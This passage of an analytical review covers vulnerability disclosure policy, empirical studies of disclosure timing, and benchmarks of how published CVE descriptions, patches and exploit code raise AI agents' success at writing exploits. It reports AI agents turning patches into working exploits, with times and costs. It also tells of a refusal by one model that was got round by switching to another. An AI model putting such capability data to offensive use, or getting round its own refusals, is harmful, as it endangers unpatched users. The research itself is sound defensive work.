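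Small errors in the inputs could reverse the result for cheap agents. If 35% of attackers had known of the flaw beforehand rather than 40%, publication would have increased the number of successful attacks. The example also covers only one point in time, whereas total harm depends on how long the danger lasts, as in Schneier's window of exposure.

The assumption that attackers choose systems at random is even more doubtful. An agent can check a server's version before attacking, so it doesn't have to waste attempts on patched systems. Patching half the systems then protects that half without making the rest any safer. If agents have enough attempts to reach every unpatched system, adding attackers barely changes the number of victims, which depends almost entirely on θ. That would strengthen the case for publishing information that gets people to patch.

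### When both sides get faster

Defenders have agents too, but two models from 2026 suggest that equal help for both sides can still change the balance between them. Both models look at AI capability rather than publication, but the processes they describe determine whether θ can keep up.

Landolt and colleagues model a race in weekly rounds. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch, and then wait nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or reverse-engineer the patch. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the modelled frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's overall losses hardly changed. Better models speed up every step except installation, so attackers who are ready earlier have longer to do damage. When only the defender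 had Mythos and the attacker was one generation behind, the frequency fell to 0.26 and the defender's losses fell by more than a quarter.

Those figures are rough because nobody can observe how often a model completes each step in a week. The researchers instead had five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimate the rates from benchmark results. The direction of the result is more believable than the exact numbers because it follows from the defender having more tasks to complete. The attacker's skill at reverse-engineering patches mattered least of all the abilities tested, because writing an exploit from an independent discovery worked about as well. If that is right, hiding what a patch fixes achieves little against attackers who can find the flaw themselves.

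Cosandal and colleagues model unpatched flaws as a queue. Attackers gather around each flaw and attract more attackers, while defenders try to discover it and then work through their backlog of patches. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity, which is the rate at which they can patch minus the rate at which new flaws appear. Beyond either limit, a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attacks that the average becomes infinite. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest, which prevents this runaway growth.

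Defenders can fall behind even if AI speeds up attacker recruitment and flaw discovery equally. Suppose each attacker attracts three others a week and attackers leave at a rate of two a week, so the crowd's net growth rate is one. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1.5, which is fast enough. If AI doubles both recruitment and discovery but attackers leave no faster, net growth rises to four while discovery rises only to three.

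In this model, publication can speed up discovery by telling defenders about a flaw, but it gives them no more time or staff to patch it. Cosandal and colleagues find that a defender with a fixed budget does best when the discovery rate equals spare patching capacity, so improving only the faster of the two is wasteful. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) adds that staff get worse at deciding which flaws are urgent when they have too many to handle. An overloaded organisation may therefore read every advisory and still patch no faster. Publication then hardly changes θ, and when that was so, publishing did harm even in the cheap-agents example.

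### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over publication comes from different guesses about the quantities in the formula. The table lists the guesses that favour publishing details and exploits and those that favour withholding them.

| Question | Quantity | Favours publishing | Favours withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many attackers would know of the flaw anyway? | m before publication | Many, because others find the same flaw or read the patch | Few, because a flaw that anyone could find may be one that nobody has looked for |
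| How much does the published material help an attacker or an agent? | The rise in F | Little, because capable attackers write their own exploits | A lot, because many attackers can run code they could not write |
| How much more do users protect themselves because of it? | The rise in θ, or the fall in n | A lot, because it provides tests, detection rules and a reason to patch | Little, because the record and the patch already tell them what to do |
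| How soon do attacks begin? | m and F over time, compared with θ | So soon after the patch that further delay gains nothing | Late enough that a delay gives users time to patch |
| Can anyone keep the material from attackers? | m and F while it is restricted | No, because members leak it and others rebuild it | Yes, for long enough to matter |

People can give different answers for different kinds of knowledge without contradicting themselves. The Linux kernel's rule, for example, assumes that m is already high for flaws found with AI but that F still depends on having working code. Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a full write-up still raises m or F after the patch is out.

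The third question gets less attention than the first two, although its answer can reverse the result. Even if attacks rise sharply after a publication, we can't tell whether users are worse off without also measuring how many more of them patched. That increase has to be measured against what they would have done if only a bare record and a fix had been published, since few people propose withholding those.

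## What studies of disclosure timing found

Researchers in the main studies of disclosure compared flaws that people had handled differently for their own reasons, and those reasons may also have affected the outcomes. None of the researchers could randomly choose which flaws to publish and which to hide. The data end in 2020, so they show how human attackers behaved.

### Serious flaws attract both exploit code and attacks

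Kenna Security, which sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned a series of reports from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. The first, *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code for it existed. *Volume 7* covers 59,695 CVE records published from 2017 to 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of these flaws, sensors detected attacks on 3.7%, and 1.3% had both. Attackers therefore exploited one in five of the flaws with public code and about one in 39 of the others, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

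That doesn't show that the code caused the attacks. A serious flaw in a popular product interests both people who publish exploits and people who break into computers. Suppose there are 100 serious flaws and 900 minor ones, and researchers publish code for 50 of each. Attackers ignore the published code and go after 60% of the serious flaws and 2% of the minor ones. They would attack 31 of the 100 flaws with code and 47 of the 900 without. Flaws with code would be attacked about six times as often, even though the code had no effect.

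The selection problem affects every study in this field. One remedy is to compare each flaw with itself before and after publication, which removes lasting differences such as severity. But the date of publication is not random either. A vendor may publish because somebody noticed an attack, and attackers may hurry when they expect a flaw to become public. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, mention the exploit file used against the security company RSA in 2011, which attackers sent to 15 organisations in the two weeks before disclosure.

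### Publicity makes vendors patch sooner

Schneier credited publicity with making vendors fix flaws faster, while Spafford doubted that it did. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested the claim in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using CERT/CC and SecurityFocus records on 420 vulnerabilities. Because one flaw can affect several vendors' products, they had 1,429 flaw-vendor pairs to study.

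The researchers found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing the patch on any day while the flaw is secret, it has a chance of nearly 2.5% once the flaw is public, and the average wait drops from 100 days to a little over 40. This example assumes a constant daily chance, which real vendors don't have. The researchers estimated that instant disclosure brings the patch forward by 35 days.

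This is good evidence for Schneier's side, though selection effects could explain part of the result. Finders may publish sooner when a flaw looks easy to fix, and a vendor whose patch is nearly ready may agree to an earlier date. The data also come from the early 2000s, when few vendors faced deadlines like Project Zero's. A company that already expects publication on day 90 has less room to speed up its patches.

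Whether users benefit from getting a patch 35 days sooner depends on what attackers do before it arrives. If a vendor would take 100 days to patch a vulnerability kept secret and 65 days to patch a published one, publication lowers users' total risk before the patch only if it raises their daily risk by less than 54%. Users who can switch off the vulnerable feature can tolerate a larger increase.

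### What decoy machines recorded in 2002 and 2003

To study how attackers respond, Arora and colleagues, whose formula for the number of attacks appeared above, used traffic recorded by 14 honeypots running Windows, Linux and other systems. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact these machines, so nearly all the traffic was suspect. The recordings covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and checked the traffic for known signatures of attacks on them.

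They sorted the flaws into three groups for each period: secret, published without a patch, and patched. The finding about which group attackers preferred depended on the method.

| Attacks per machine per day | Secret | Published, no patch | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Difference from patched flaws, comparing different flaws | +0.33 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Difference from patched flaws, comparing each flaw with itself | −0.28 | −0.17 | 0 |

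In the first two rows, patched flaws look the safest. But when the researchers compared each flaw with itself at different stages, patched flaws attracted the most attacks. Presumably attackers had never cared about many of the patched flaws, which lowered their average in the first two rows. This is an example of the selection problem, so the last row is the most reliable. It implies that publishing a flaw adds about 0.11 attacks per machine per day and that releasing a patch adds another 0.17.

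A simpler calculation in the same paper gives a much larger effect for publication, 0.74 attacks a day, but it contains a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, and the calculation treats this drop as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign cuts the estimate to about 0.25, which is smaller than the original figure's reported standard error of 0.33. The correction also eliminates the estimated benefit of patching a known flaw, which was 0.48 fewer attacks a day.

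Their most interesting result comes from modeling attacks on flaws over time. When a patch revealed a flaw that nobody had published, attacks spiked and then declined. When the flaw was already public, attacks dropped as soon as the patch came out and then slowly rose again. The researchers concluded that attackers learn from patches and count on users being slow to install them. The first attack came after an average of 16 days when a flaw was published with a patch, compared with 40 days when it was published without one. This is consistent with attackers learning from the patch, although the two groups contained different flaws.

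This model's estimates are hard to believe because it predicts more than 30 attacks a day on a single machine in some cases, while the highest average recorded for any of the three groups in any period was about 2.4. The models also give conflicting results. The researchers write in the abstract that published flaws without a patch attract fewer attacks than patched ones, but in the conclusion they write that the unpatched flaws are exploited more often.

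Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, so a few popular flaws could have produced most of these patterns. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and they count attempts rather than damage. The study supports the view that a patch informs attackers as well as protecting users, but it doesn't reliably measure how much publication increases attacks.

### Attacks that start sooner and end sooner

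*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), a later study with far more data, compared flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws that went through a limited channel first. It drew on 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for traffic that looks like an attack. The systems belonged to 960 firms, all clients of one security provider. The alerts dated from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper.

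The researchers used three statistical models. The first treated an attack like a new product and traced how quickly it spread from firm to firm. The second estimated the risk that a firm not yet attacked would be attacked on a given day. The third counted attacks. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster, reach more firms and arrive sooner, but it did not change the total number of attacks.

That last finding seems to contradict the fear that publication multiplies attacks. An earlier version of the work, Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, also used alerts from 960 clients and found a slight fall in attack volume. Neither version found a rise, but they don't independently confirm each other. All the firms were paying for professional protection, and the result may not hold for firms that weren't.

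In a post for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explain the unchanged total by noting that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Attackers give up on a flaw when exploiting it stops working, so the early end suggests that defenders protected themselves faster. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the attackers' behaviour, and attackers may have moved on for other reasons. The researchers described their result as a measure of the trade-off and did not conclude that limited disclosure was better.

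Attacks that come earlier can do more harm even if their total number stays the same. A thousand attempts in the first week, when most systems are still vulnerable, will succeed more often than a thousand spread over the following year. If defenders also act sooner, that offsets some of the added harm, but alert counts can't measure how much because they record attempts, not break-ins.

Another weakness of the alerts is that an intrusion detection system recognises an attack only when it has a rule for it. Public details help security companies write the rule, so some of the apparent speed of attacks after full disclosure may be due to earlier detection.

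Full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws were being reported. The researchers suggest that attackers may deliberately strike when defenders are busy. By the standards of 2006, security staff are now busy all the time. Taken at face value, this finding means that full disclosure now does more harm than it did then, unless defenders' tools have kept pace.

### What happened when zero-days became public

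Honeypots and network alerts rarely catch the quiet use of an undisclosed flaw, so Bilge and Dumitras looked for it in old records. The antivirus company Symantec had logged the program files that 11 million Windows computers had downloaded since February 2008. Bilge and Dumitras started from flaws with CVE numbers, found the malware known to exploit each one, and searched the log for the hashes of the malicious files. If a file appeared there before the flaw became public, they counted the flaw as a zero-day.

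The study found 18 flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had not been known as zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days, with a median of about eight months. So Rauch's claim that attackers sometimes had exploits for months or years was correct, at least for these flaws. But attacks on 15 of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied.

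After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files per day rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras think this growth came mainly from other criminals adding a proven exploit to their own malware. Of the flaws they studied that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, 42% were first attacked within 30 days.

The factor of 100,000 needs more caution than any other number in this literature because it compares two different measures. The researchers counted downloads of malicious files for the period before disclosure and detections by antivirus software for the period after it. The two data sets also cover different computers, so part of the jump at disclosure comes from the change in data. That change could fully explain a doubling, but it could not easily explain a rise of several orders of magnitude.

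Their method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported, often because the attack used a document or a web page rather than a program file. It could also overcount, because an existing malware family might have added an exploit later, making the family's older files look like early attacks. This could have happened with the two flaws that reached the most computers before disclosure, about 450,000 and 1.5 million, which were linked to several malware families.

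A targeted zero-day attack harms a few victims, who can't defend themselves while the flaw is secret. Disclosure gives them a chance to act but exposes everyone else to common criminals. Total attack counts don't show this shift in who is at risk, and the two groups may differ in importance and in their ability to respond.

The 18 flaws are also weak evidence about how often secrecy fails, because attackers had found all of them and the study does not estimate what share of all undisclosed flaws they represent.

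### Exploit code before the patch

These studies mostly treat disclosure as one event. Kenna Security's reports are more relevant to the dispute over exploits because they examine whether exploit code was released before or after the patch.

Of the more than 18,000 CVE records from 2019, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* studied the 473 flaws with evidence of attacks by mid-2020. For three quarters of these flaws, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected an attack. Organisations typically needed a month after the patch to fix half of their vulnerable machines, while attacks took about two and a half months to reach half of their eventual spread. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks ran an average of 47 days earlier.

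Kenna Security acknowledged another explanation in *Responsible Exposure?*, its announcement of the results. Published code might help security companies detect attacks that were already happening. Wade Baker of Cyentia still thought that "where there's smoke, there's fire", meaning that publishing the code probably contributed to attacks.

Volume 7 tested this with more data, from nearly 500 organisations and 13 million machines. The gap grew to 98 days on average, partly because the analysts followed the flaws for longer. They then examined three possible effects of early exploit code:

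- **Earlier repair.** In the first year, organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit code came first, and 53 days when the patch came first.
- **Earlier detection.** If attacks had been going on unseen, detections should jump on the day a security company releases a signature for them. Less than 0.2% of all detections fell on that day, close to what an even spread over two years would produce. Signatures also tended to arrive later when the exploit came before the patch.
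- **Earlier attack.** With the other two explanations rejected, the analysts concluded that early code helps attackers and harms defenders.

The detection test is useful, and it also makes it less likely that Mitra and Ransbotham saw only earlier detection. It is slightly less reliable than the overall figure suggests, because for 17% of flaws the first detection anywhere came on the day of the signature, and attackers may well have started earlier in those cases.

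The 98-day figure is less convincing, because Kenna Security counted from the release of the patch. Suppose attackers start to exploit two flaws 100 days after publication, and the vendor patches one immediately and the other after 60 days. Counted from the patch, attacks on the second flaw begin 60 days earlier, although the attackers were no faster. When an exploit comes out first, the patch is by definition later than the exploit, so some of the 98 days must reflect late patches. Readers can't tell from the report how many.

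The repair figures have a similar problem. The analysts counted repair time from the publication of the CVE record, so it includes any time customers spent waiting for a patch to be released. The ten-day difference could come entirely from vendors' delay. Kenna Security also treats the result as evidence against the claim that early exploit code makes vendors release patches sooner, but it measured how quickly customers installed patches. The 2010 vendor study looked at release dates and found that disclosure sped them up, which is compatible with Kenna Security's result.

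Selection also affects Kenna Security's estimate of how much releasing exploits before patches harms defenders. Some flaws have early exploit code because somebody caught an attacker using them, so they naturally show early attacks. Researchers who publish code before the patch may have had little to do with those attacks. The estimate is therefore much weaker than Kenna's conclusion that early release harms defenders. That conclusion is probably right, because it fits the other evidence and there is no sign that early release offsets the harm by getting patches installed faster.

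### Most exploit code comes out after the patch

Kenna Security's comparison also concerns a minority of exploits. *State of Exploit Development*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, examined 11,079 Exploit-DB entries with CVE numbers. Only 14% appeared before the patch. Half appeared within a month after it, and the average exploit appeared 37 days after the patch.

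These figures leave out the roughly three quarters of Exploit-DB entries that have no CVE number, and every exploit that its author kept private. They measure when authors published exploit code, and attackers may have had their own long before. Bilge and Dumitras found public release dates for the exploits of only four of their 18 zero-days. Each of the four exploits was released within a day of the flaw's disclosure, and by then attackers had been using the flaw for at least eight months.

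Unit 42 also found that 80% of the exploits were public before the CVE record, by an average of 23 days. This is partly because records can be slow to appear. Kenna Security found that only 16% of the 473 flaws it studied followed the most common order of events, and that more than 100 other orders occurred. A study that dates disclosure by the CVE record will sometimes count attacks as "before disclosure" when the exploit was already public.

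Most of today's arguments are about code published after the patch, and the evidence on that question is thin. The closest thing to a test is in Kenna Security's first volume, which found that detections of attacks on a flaw jump five-fold when exploit code comes out. This is more informative than the seven-fold difference in the same report because it compares attacks before and after the code appears. But detections may also rise because new code leads to new detection rules, or because news of the flaw is spreading anyway. Volume 7 found that flaws with public code accounted for nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, even though only about a third of the exploited flaws had public code. This may be because code lets many more people attack, or because people write code for the flaws that everyone wants to use.

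None of the studies separates a proof of concept from a working exploit or a packaged tool. Kenna Security counted all of them as exploit code, and Arora and colleagues even included written explanations of how to exploit a flaw. The studies therefore don't show whether publishing a crash demonstration is safer than publishing a Metasploit module.

### How far the results apply to AI agents

The studies support the claim that when a flaw is public, vendors release patches sooner and attackers start sooner. Attackers also learn from the patches themselves. Releasing exploit code before a patch probably does more harm than good. Beyond that, the studies don't settle whether earlier publication leaves users better or worse off, because none measured losses. Kenna Security tracked both repairs and attacks, but its sensors recorded attempted attacks, including some against organisations that may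 not have had the vulnerable product.

The results about attackers are the most likely to be out of date. The gap between 16 and 40 days in the honeypot study plausibly reflects the extra time people needed to build an exploit without a patch to learn from. An agent that can do the work in hours would reduce both numbers and remove most of the gap. If agents can also find the flaw without the patch, withholding the patch or its details will delay them less than it delayed attackers in 2003.

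The unchanged total number of attacks in Mitra and Ransbotham's study may also depend on human limits. A person who starts attacking one flaw usually has less time for another, so the faster attacks on fully disclosed flaws could have ended sooner partly because the attackers had moved on. An attacker using agents, with enough computing power, can keep trying last year's exploits while adding new ones, so total attacks could rise.

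The same limits may explain why attackers ignored most flaws. They exploited 44 of the 328 in the honeypot study and 3.7% of those in Kenna Security's data. Some of the rest were presumably useless to attackers, but others may not have been worth a skilled person's time. Agents that are cheap to run would make more of them worth attacking, including flaws with no published exploit code.

The results about repair may stay valid longer, since a hospital or a factory still has to test a patch and schedule a restart of its machines. But if vendors use AI to write patches in days, publicity can no longer make a patch arrive 35 days sooner, so the main benefit measured in 2010 shrinks along with the main drawback.

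Project Zero's switch to fixed publication dates could provide better evidence than any of these studies. The team will shorten its deadline in February 2027, and flaws reported shortly before and after that change should be similar in severity and in the products they affect. Vendors know about the change in advance and may prepare for it, but the publication date will no longer depend on how the fix is going. Researchers could compare when patches, exploits and attacks appeared for the two groups, in a period when attackers have AI agents.

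## How much does published knowledge add to what an AI agent can do?

Researchers who test AI agents can run the controlled experiment that the disclosure studies lacked. They give an agent the same task with and without a piece of published knowledge and compare the success rates. The difference is the uplift from that knowledge. In the formula for the number of attacks, uplift mainly raises F, the share of attackers who can get an exploit cheaply enough to use it.

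### With a description and without one

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built a simple agent around OpenAI's GPT-4 and tested it on 15 known flaws in open-source software. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the CVE description, but only one (7%) without it. Nine other models exploited none, even with the description.

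The gap between 13 and one is too wide to be luck, but 15 flaws are too few to show how much a description usually helps. The researchers tested only flaws they could reproduce, which may have left out harder ones. They also counted a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked, while a single attempt with the description worked only 40% of the time. The agent could also search the web, so some of the gain may have come from write-ups or attack code that the description helped it find.

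Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but could exploit only one of them. The description therefore probably helped with more than finding the flaw, and it may have supplied details that the agent needed for the attack.

GPT-4 is also an old model by now, and a better one might need the description less or make more use of it.

Later tests found a smaller gain. *CVE-Bench* (2025) reports that agents exploited up to 13% of a set of web application flaws without descriptions of them and up to 25% with descriptions. One agent did better without the descriptions because it could look for easier flaws than the ones described. Real attackers who only want access can do the same.

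*CyberGym* (2025) covers 1,507 memory-handling flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent always had the source code and had to write a proof of concept that crashed the old version of the program but not the fixed one. With GPT-4.1, it succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws with the code alone and on about 9% when it also had a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long. Also giving the agent the crash location, and then the patch, raised the rate much further.

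These descriptions came from developers' notes on their fixes, and the benchmark left out flaws whose notes were uninformative, so an ordinary CVE record might help less. Some of the uplift may also have come from the model's memory of old flaws. On the 142 flaws published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent succeeded five times without a description and eight times with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But statistical tests on four models found no clear sign that memory mattered.

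| Test | Model | Without a description | With a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 known flaws, 2024 | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% |
| Web application flaws, March 2025 | Best agent in each setting | 13% | 25% |
| 1,507 memory flaws, June 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9% |

In the two later tests, a description roughly doubled or tripled the success rate. That is still a large increase, but the thirteenfold difference from 2024 is not typical.

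### Patches, source code and advisories

The description of a flaw is usually published first, and more information follows. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, followed this order for 100 web flaws. They asked two models for a proof of concept at each stage, tested the results on working copies of the software, and then gave the models further help of their own.

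| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| The description | 8% | 8% |
| Plus the patch | 13% | 20% |
| Plus the full source files that the patch changed | 21% | 34% |
| Plus other relevant functions and how to reach them | 38% | 54% |
| Plus worked examples, reasoning prompts and feedback on failures | 68% | 72% |

The first three rows use only what a maintainer or a database had published for each flaw. Most failures at that point occurred because the model lacked information about the application's layout, such as the location of a vulnerable page. The software was open source, so this information was also public, but someone had to pick out the relevant parts. An agent that can browse the code might find them itself, so 8% is a poor guide to what an attacker can do with a description today.

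More text about a flaw doesn't always help a model exploit it. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models six amounts of information about 68 flaws. The models improved substantially when they received the NVD's data as well as the CVE number and description. Adding security advisories and related material from GitHub then made little difference, perhaps because these sources often repeat one another. The NVD data that helped are the kind NIST now adds only to priority records.

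Another model, GPT-5.2, scored the exploits in this study by comparing each one with a published exploit from Exploit-DB. It gave each up to 26 points, some of them for safety and documentation. Nobody ran the exploits, so one could score well and still not work. The result is therefore better evidence about which information models use than about how many attacks they could carry out.

A flaw's location can be as important for an agent to know as its type. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents attack 15 web applications that contained 110 flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the flaws when it knew only an application's address, and 33.0% with more concrete hints. The most detailed hints named the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each. In a second test, agents that already had a foothold tried to spread through simulated company networks. GPT-5.5 completed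 31.7% of those tasks without hints and 46.3% with them.

These hints described one particular target, but a public record describes a product, so an attacker still has to find out whether a target runs it and how it is set up. Such details mattered a lot when Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, asked agents to reproduce 80 web flaws from published reports. The agents often failed because they could not set up the software correctly, and their performance fell by more than a third when the login details were incomplete. An attacker doesn't have to install the software, because the victim already has, but often won't have a login.

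### From a patch to an exploit

A patch usually reveals more about a vulnerability than a description does. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how far Anthropic's models could get toward an exploit when given a patch. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, switched off the safeguards that limit such work in its public models.

Their first test used 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. The model received the changed source code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the program from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, no advisory text and no report from whoever found the flaw. The researchers also removed the test Mozilla's developers had written to check the fix, because it can reveal the flaw.

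Six models had three attempts at each of the 18 flaws. Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept for 14, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8, one of the public models, managed 11, and the older Opus 4.5 managed two. In a longer run with 50 attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, and Opus 4.8 on only one.

The researchers then asked the models to turn these crashes into exploits that could run an attacker's code. Mythos Preview produced eight, the first in just under an hour and all of them in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, and two other models produced one each.

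Mozilla's fixes appeared in its public source code a median of 19 days before users received them in this sample. An attacker who had started on the first successful case when its fix appeared would have had an exploit about 18 days before the repaired Firefox came out. The researchers tested the component by itself, so the attacker would still have needed to get past the browser's other protections.

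Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so the second test was harder. It covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the system, all newer than the models' training data. For each flaw, the researchers gave the models what an attacker would have on the day the patch came out, including the old and new program files, an automatic comparison of the two, and Microsoft's short advisory.

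Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept that crashed the machine for 18 of the 21 flaws. The first took 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours and cost about $2,200 in total. For eight flaws it also built a full chain, which takes an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. The eight chains cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model completed a full chain, although Opus 4.8 had proofs of concept for 15 of the flaws.

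Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept for 13 of those 14 and developed one into a full chain.

These results support Silvanovich's view that withholding a write-up gives little protection once the patch is out, at least against someone with a model as good as Mythos Preview.

The case for withholding working exploits is stronger. Mythos Preview failed to build one for 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. Opus 4.8 failed for 16 of the Firefox flaws and all 21 Windows flaws. In each of those cases, a published exploit would have given attackers something their agent could not make in three attempts. On Windows, Opus 4.8 comes close to the worst case for openness described earlier, an agent that can probably run someone else's exploit but can't write its own. A published proof of concept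 would have helped it much less, because it could already write most of the proofs of concept itself.

The study included no runs without the patches, so it cannot show how much they contributed. Mythos Preview also finds flaws unaided, and it might have found some of these flaws without the patches. The reported times are for the fastest of three attempts. The Windows exploit chains are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. A real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

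Standard defences also limit what an agent can do. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports that, with these defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 for 120. Switching the defences on reduced the success rates substantially, though not to zero.

### When a rough idea is enough

In August 2026 the maintainers of cohttp, a web server library written in the programming language OCaml, were fixing a flaw that let outsiders request files the server was not supposed to share. According to the release notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, Sapphire Livingstone discovered and reported the flaw and helped fix it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked on the fix, said that someone was probing his website for this type of flaw within about ten minutes of the patch being posted for discussion (relayed in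 Willison, 2026).

Madhavapeddy then checked how little an attacker would have needed to know by telling his own agents only roughly what the flaw was about and having them look for it. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that he could have been exploiting the flaw "well before the public patch was available".

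This is only one success, and Madhavapeddy already knew the answer, so he could recognise a correct result at once. His rough idea may also have been more precise than a rumour that reaches an outsider. The flaw was of a very familiar type, which a model can look for systematically. A rough idea would probably help much less with a subtle flaw in a program the size of Windows.

Even so, the episode suggests that knowing a flaw exists, the least informative item on the scale of published knowledge, can now help an attacker a lot. This is a problem for any project that warns its users about a coming security release, because if the warning names the component so that people can prepare, an agent can also use it to decide where to look.

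### What structure adds

Published knowledge can give an agent new information, such as which versions of a product have a flaw. It can also make known facts faster to look up by putting them where the agent will find them, and improve the agent's planning by suggesting what to try next. A CVE record mainly provides new information, a database like Vulnify mainly makes look-up faster, and a catalogue like ATT&CK should help most with planning.

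In the study of 100 web flaws, the patch and source files raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate by 26 percentage points, selecting the relevant functions added another 20, and examples and feedback added 18. For GPT-4o, the gains were 13, 17 and 30 points. These figures allow only a rough comparison, because the split would differ if the researchers had added the help in another order, and because feedback from a failed attempt is partly new information. But for both models, more than half of the improvement came from help added after the published patch and files.

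*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a more direct test of look-up, using a group of agents that reproduce known flaws. One agent organises the raw records before the others start work. When the developers removed that agent and gave the others the raw data, the system reproduced only 9 of 15 flaws. The remaining agents had trouble interpreting the advisories and more often reached the limit on how much text they could process. In this test, organising the records helped even though it added no new facts.

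*Shell or Nothing* (2025) is more relevant to the dispute over exploits because it tested an agent that had a library of attack code already packaged for use. Removing the library made the agent less effective, but restricting its memory of its earlier actions reduced its effectiveness much more. When the developers left the software environment that each exploit needed out of the packages, the success rate fell to 3.3%. A link to exploit code on GitHub may therefore add little to an archive that agents can query until someone has worked out how to run the code.

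Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of ATT&CK as a planning aid in *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees*. They arranged 30 ATT&CK techniques in a tree, so that after each step the model had to choose the next one from a short list. They tested this on ten practice machines with 103 subtasks and compared it with PentestGPT, a system in which the model makes its own plan.

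The small model Llama-3-8B completed 13.5% of the subtasks with its own plan and 71.8% with a tree based on ATT&CK. GPT-4 rose only from 75.7% to 78.6%, or three more subtasks, and benefited mainly by needing about a third as many queries as PentestGPT. The researchers did not test a tree drawn up without ATT&CK, so a plain textbook checklist might have worked as well.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, gave a much less encouraging result. The researchers ran 13 open-source penetration-testing systems on 22 web challenges. Six had a knowledge base, usually a collection of attack inputs and notes on technique, and the researchers retested those six without it.

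| System | Score with knowledge base | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 |
| XBow-Comp | 77 | 71 |
| CyberStrike | 55 | 61 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 |

Four of the six agents did better without their knowledge base. Gaps of a few points may be chance, but the larger ones are believable because the logs show that the agents seldom consulted the material and that it often misled them when they did. LuaN1ao consulted it in only half of its runs, and look-ups made up at most 1.8% of its actions in those runs. Agents often got advice about the wrong type of flaw and spent time following it. Cruiser relied so heavily on a list of example passwords that it got stuck at login pages, which it got past once the list was removed.

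Tested attack code for a specific known flaw did help. CTFSOLVER ran its stored proofs of concept against every page it found and reliably solved a challenge built on a known CVE, which it failed without them. In about 57% of attempts to exploit a known CVE, the systems identified the right CVE but could not build a working attack. Unlike general advice about techniques, published exploit code supplies the working attack they lacked.

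Other developers have had more success with stored knowledge. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) reports that its agents consistently did worse without their security documents, so a well-chosen collection can help. *FORGE* (2026) describes a store of 1,758 technique entries and records of earlier failures. When its agents met another flaw of the same CWE type, they avoided 95.5% of the recorded dead ends. But the developers did not compare this with results from an empty store, and the agents might have avoided many of those dead ends anyway.

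### Whether stronger models need less help

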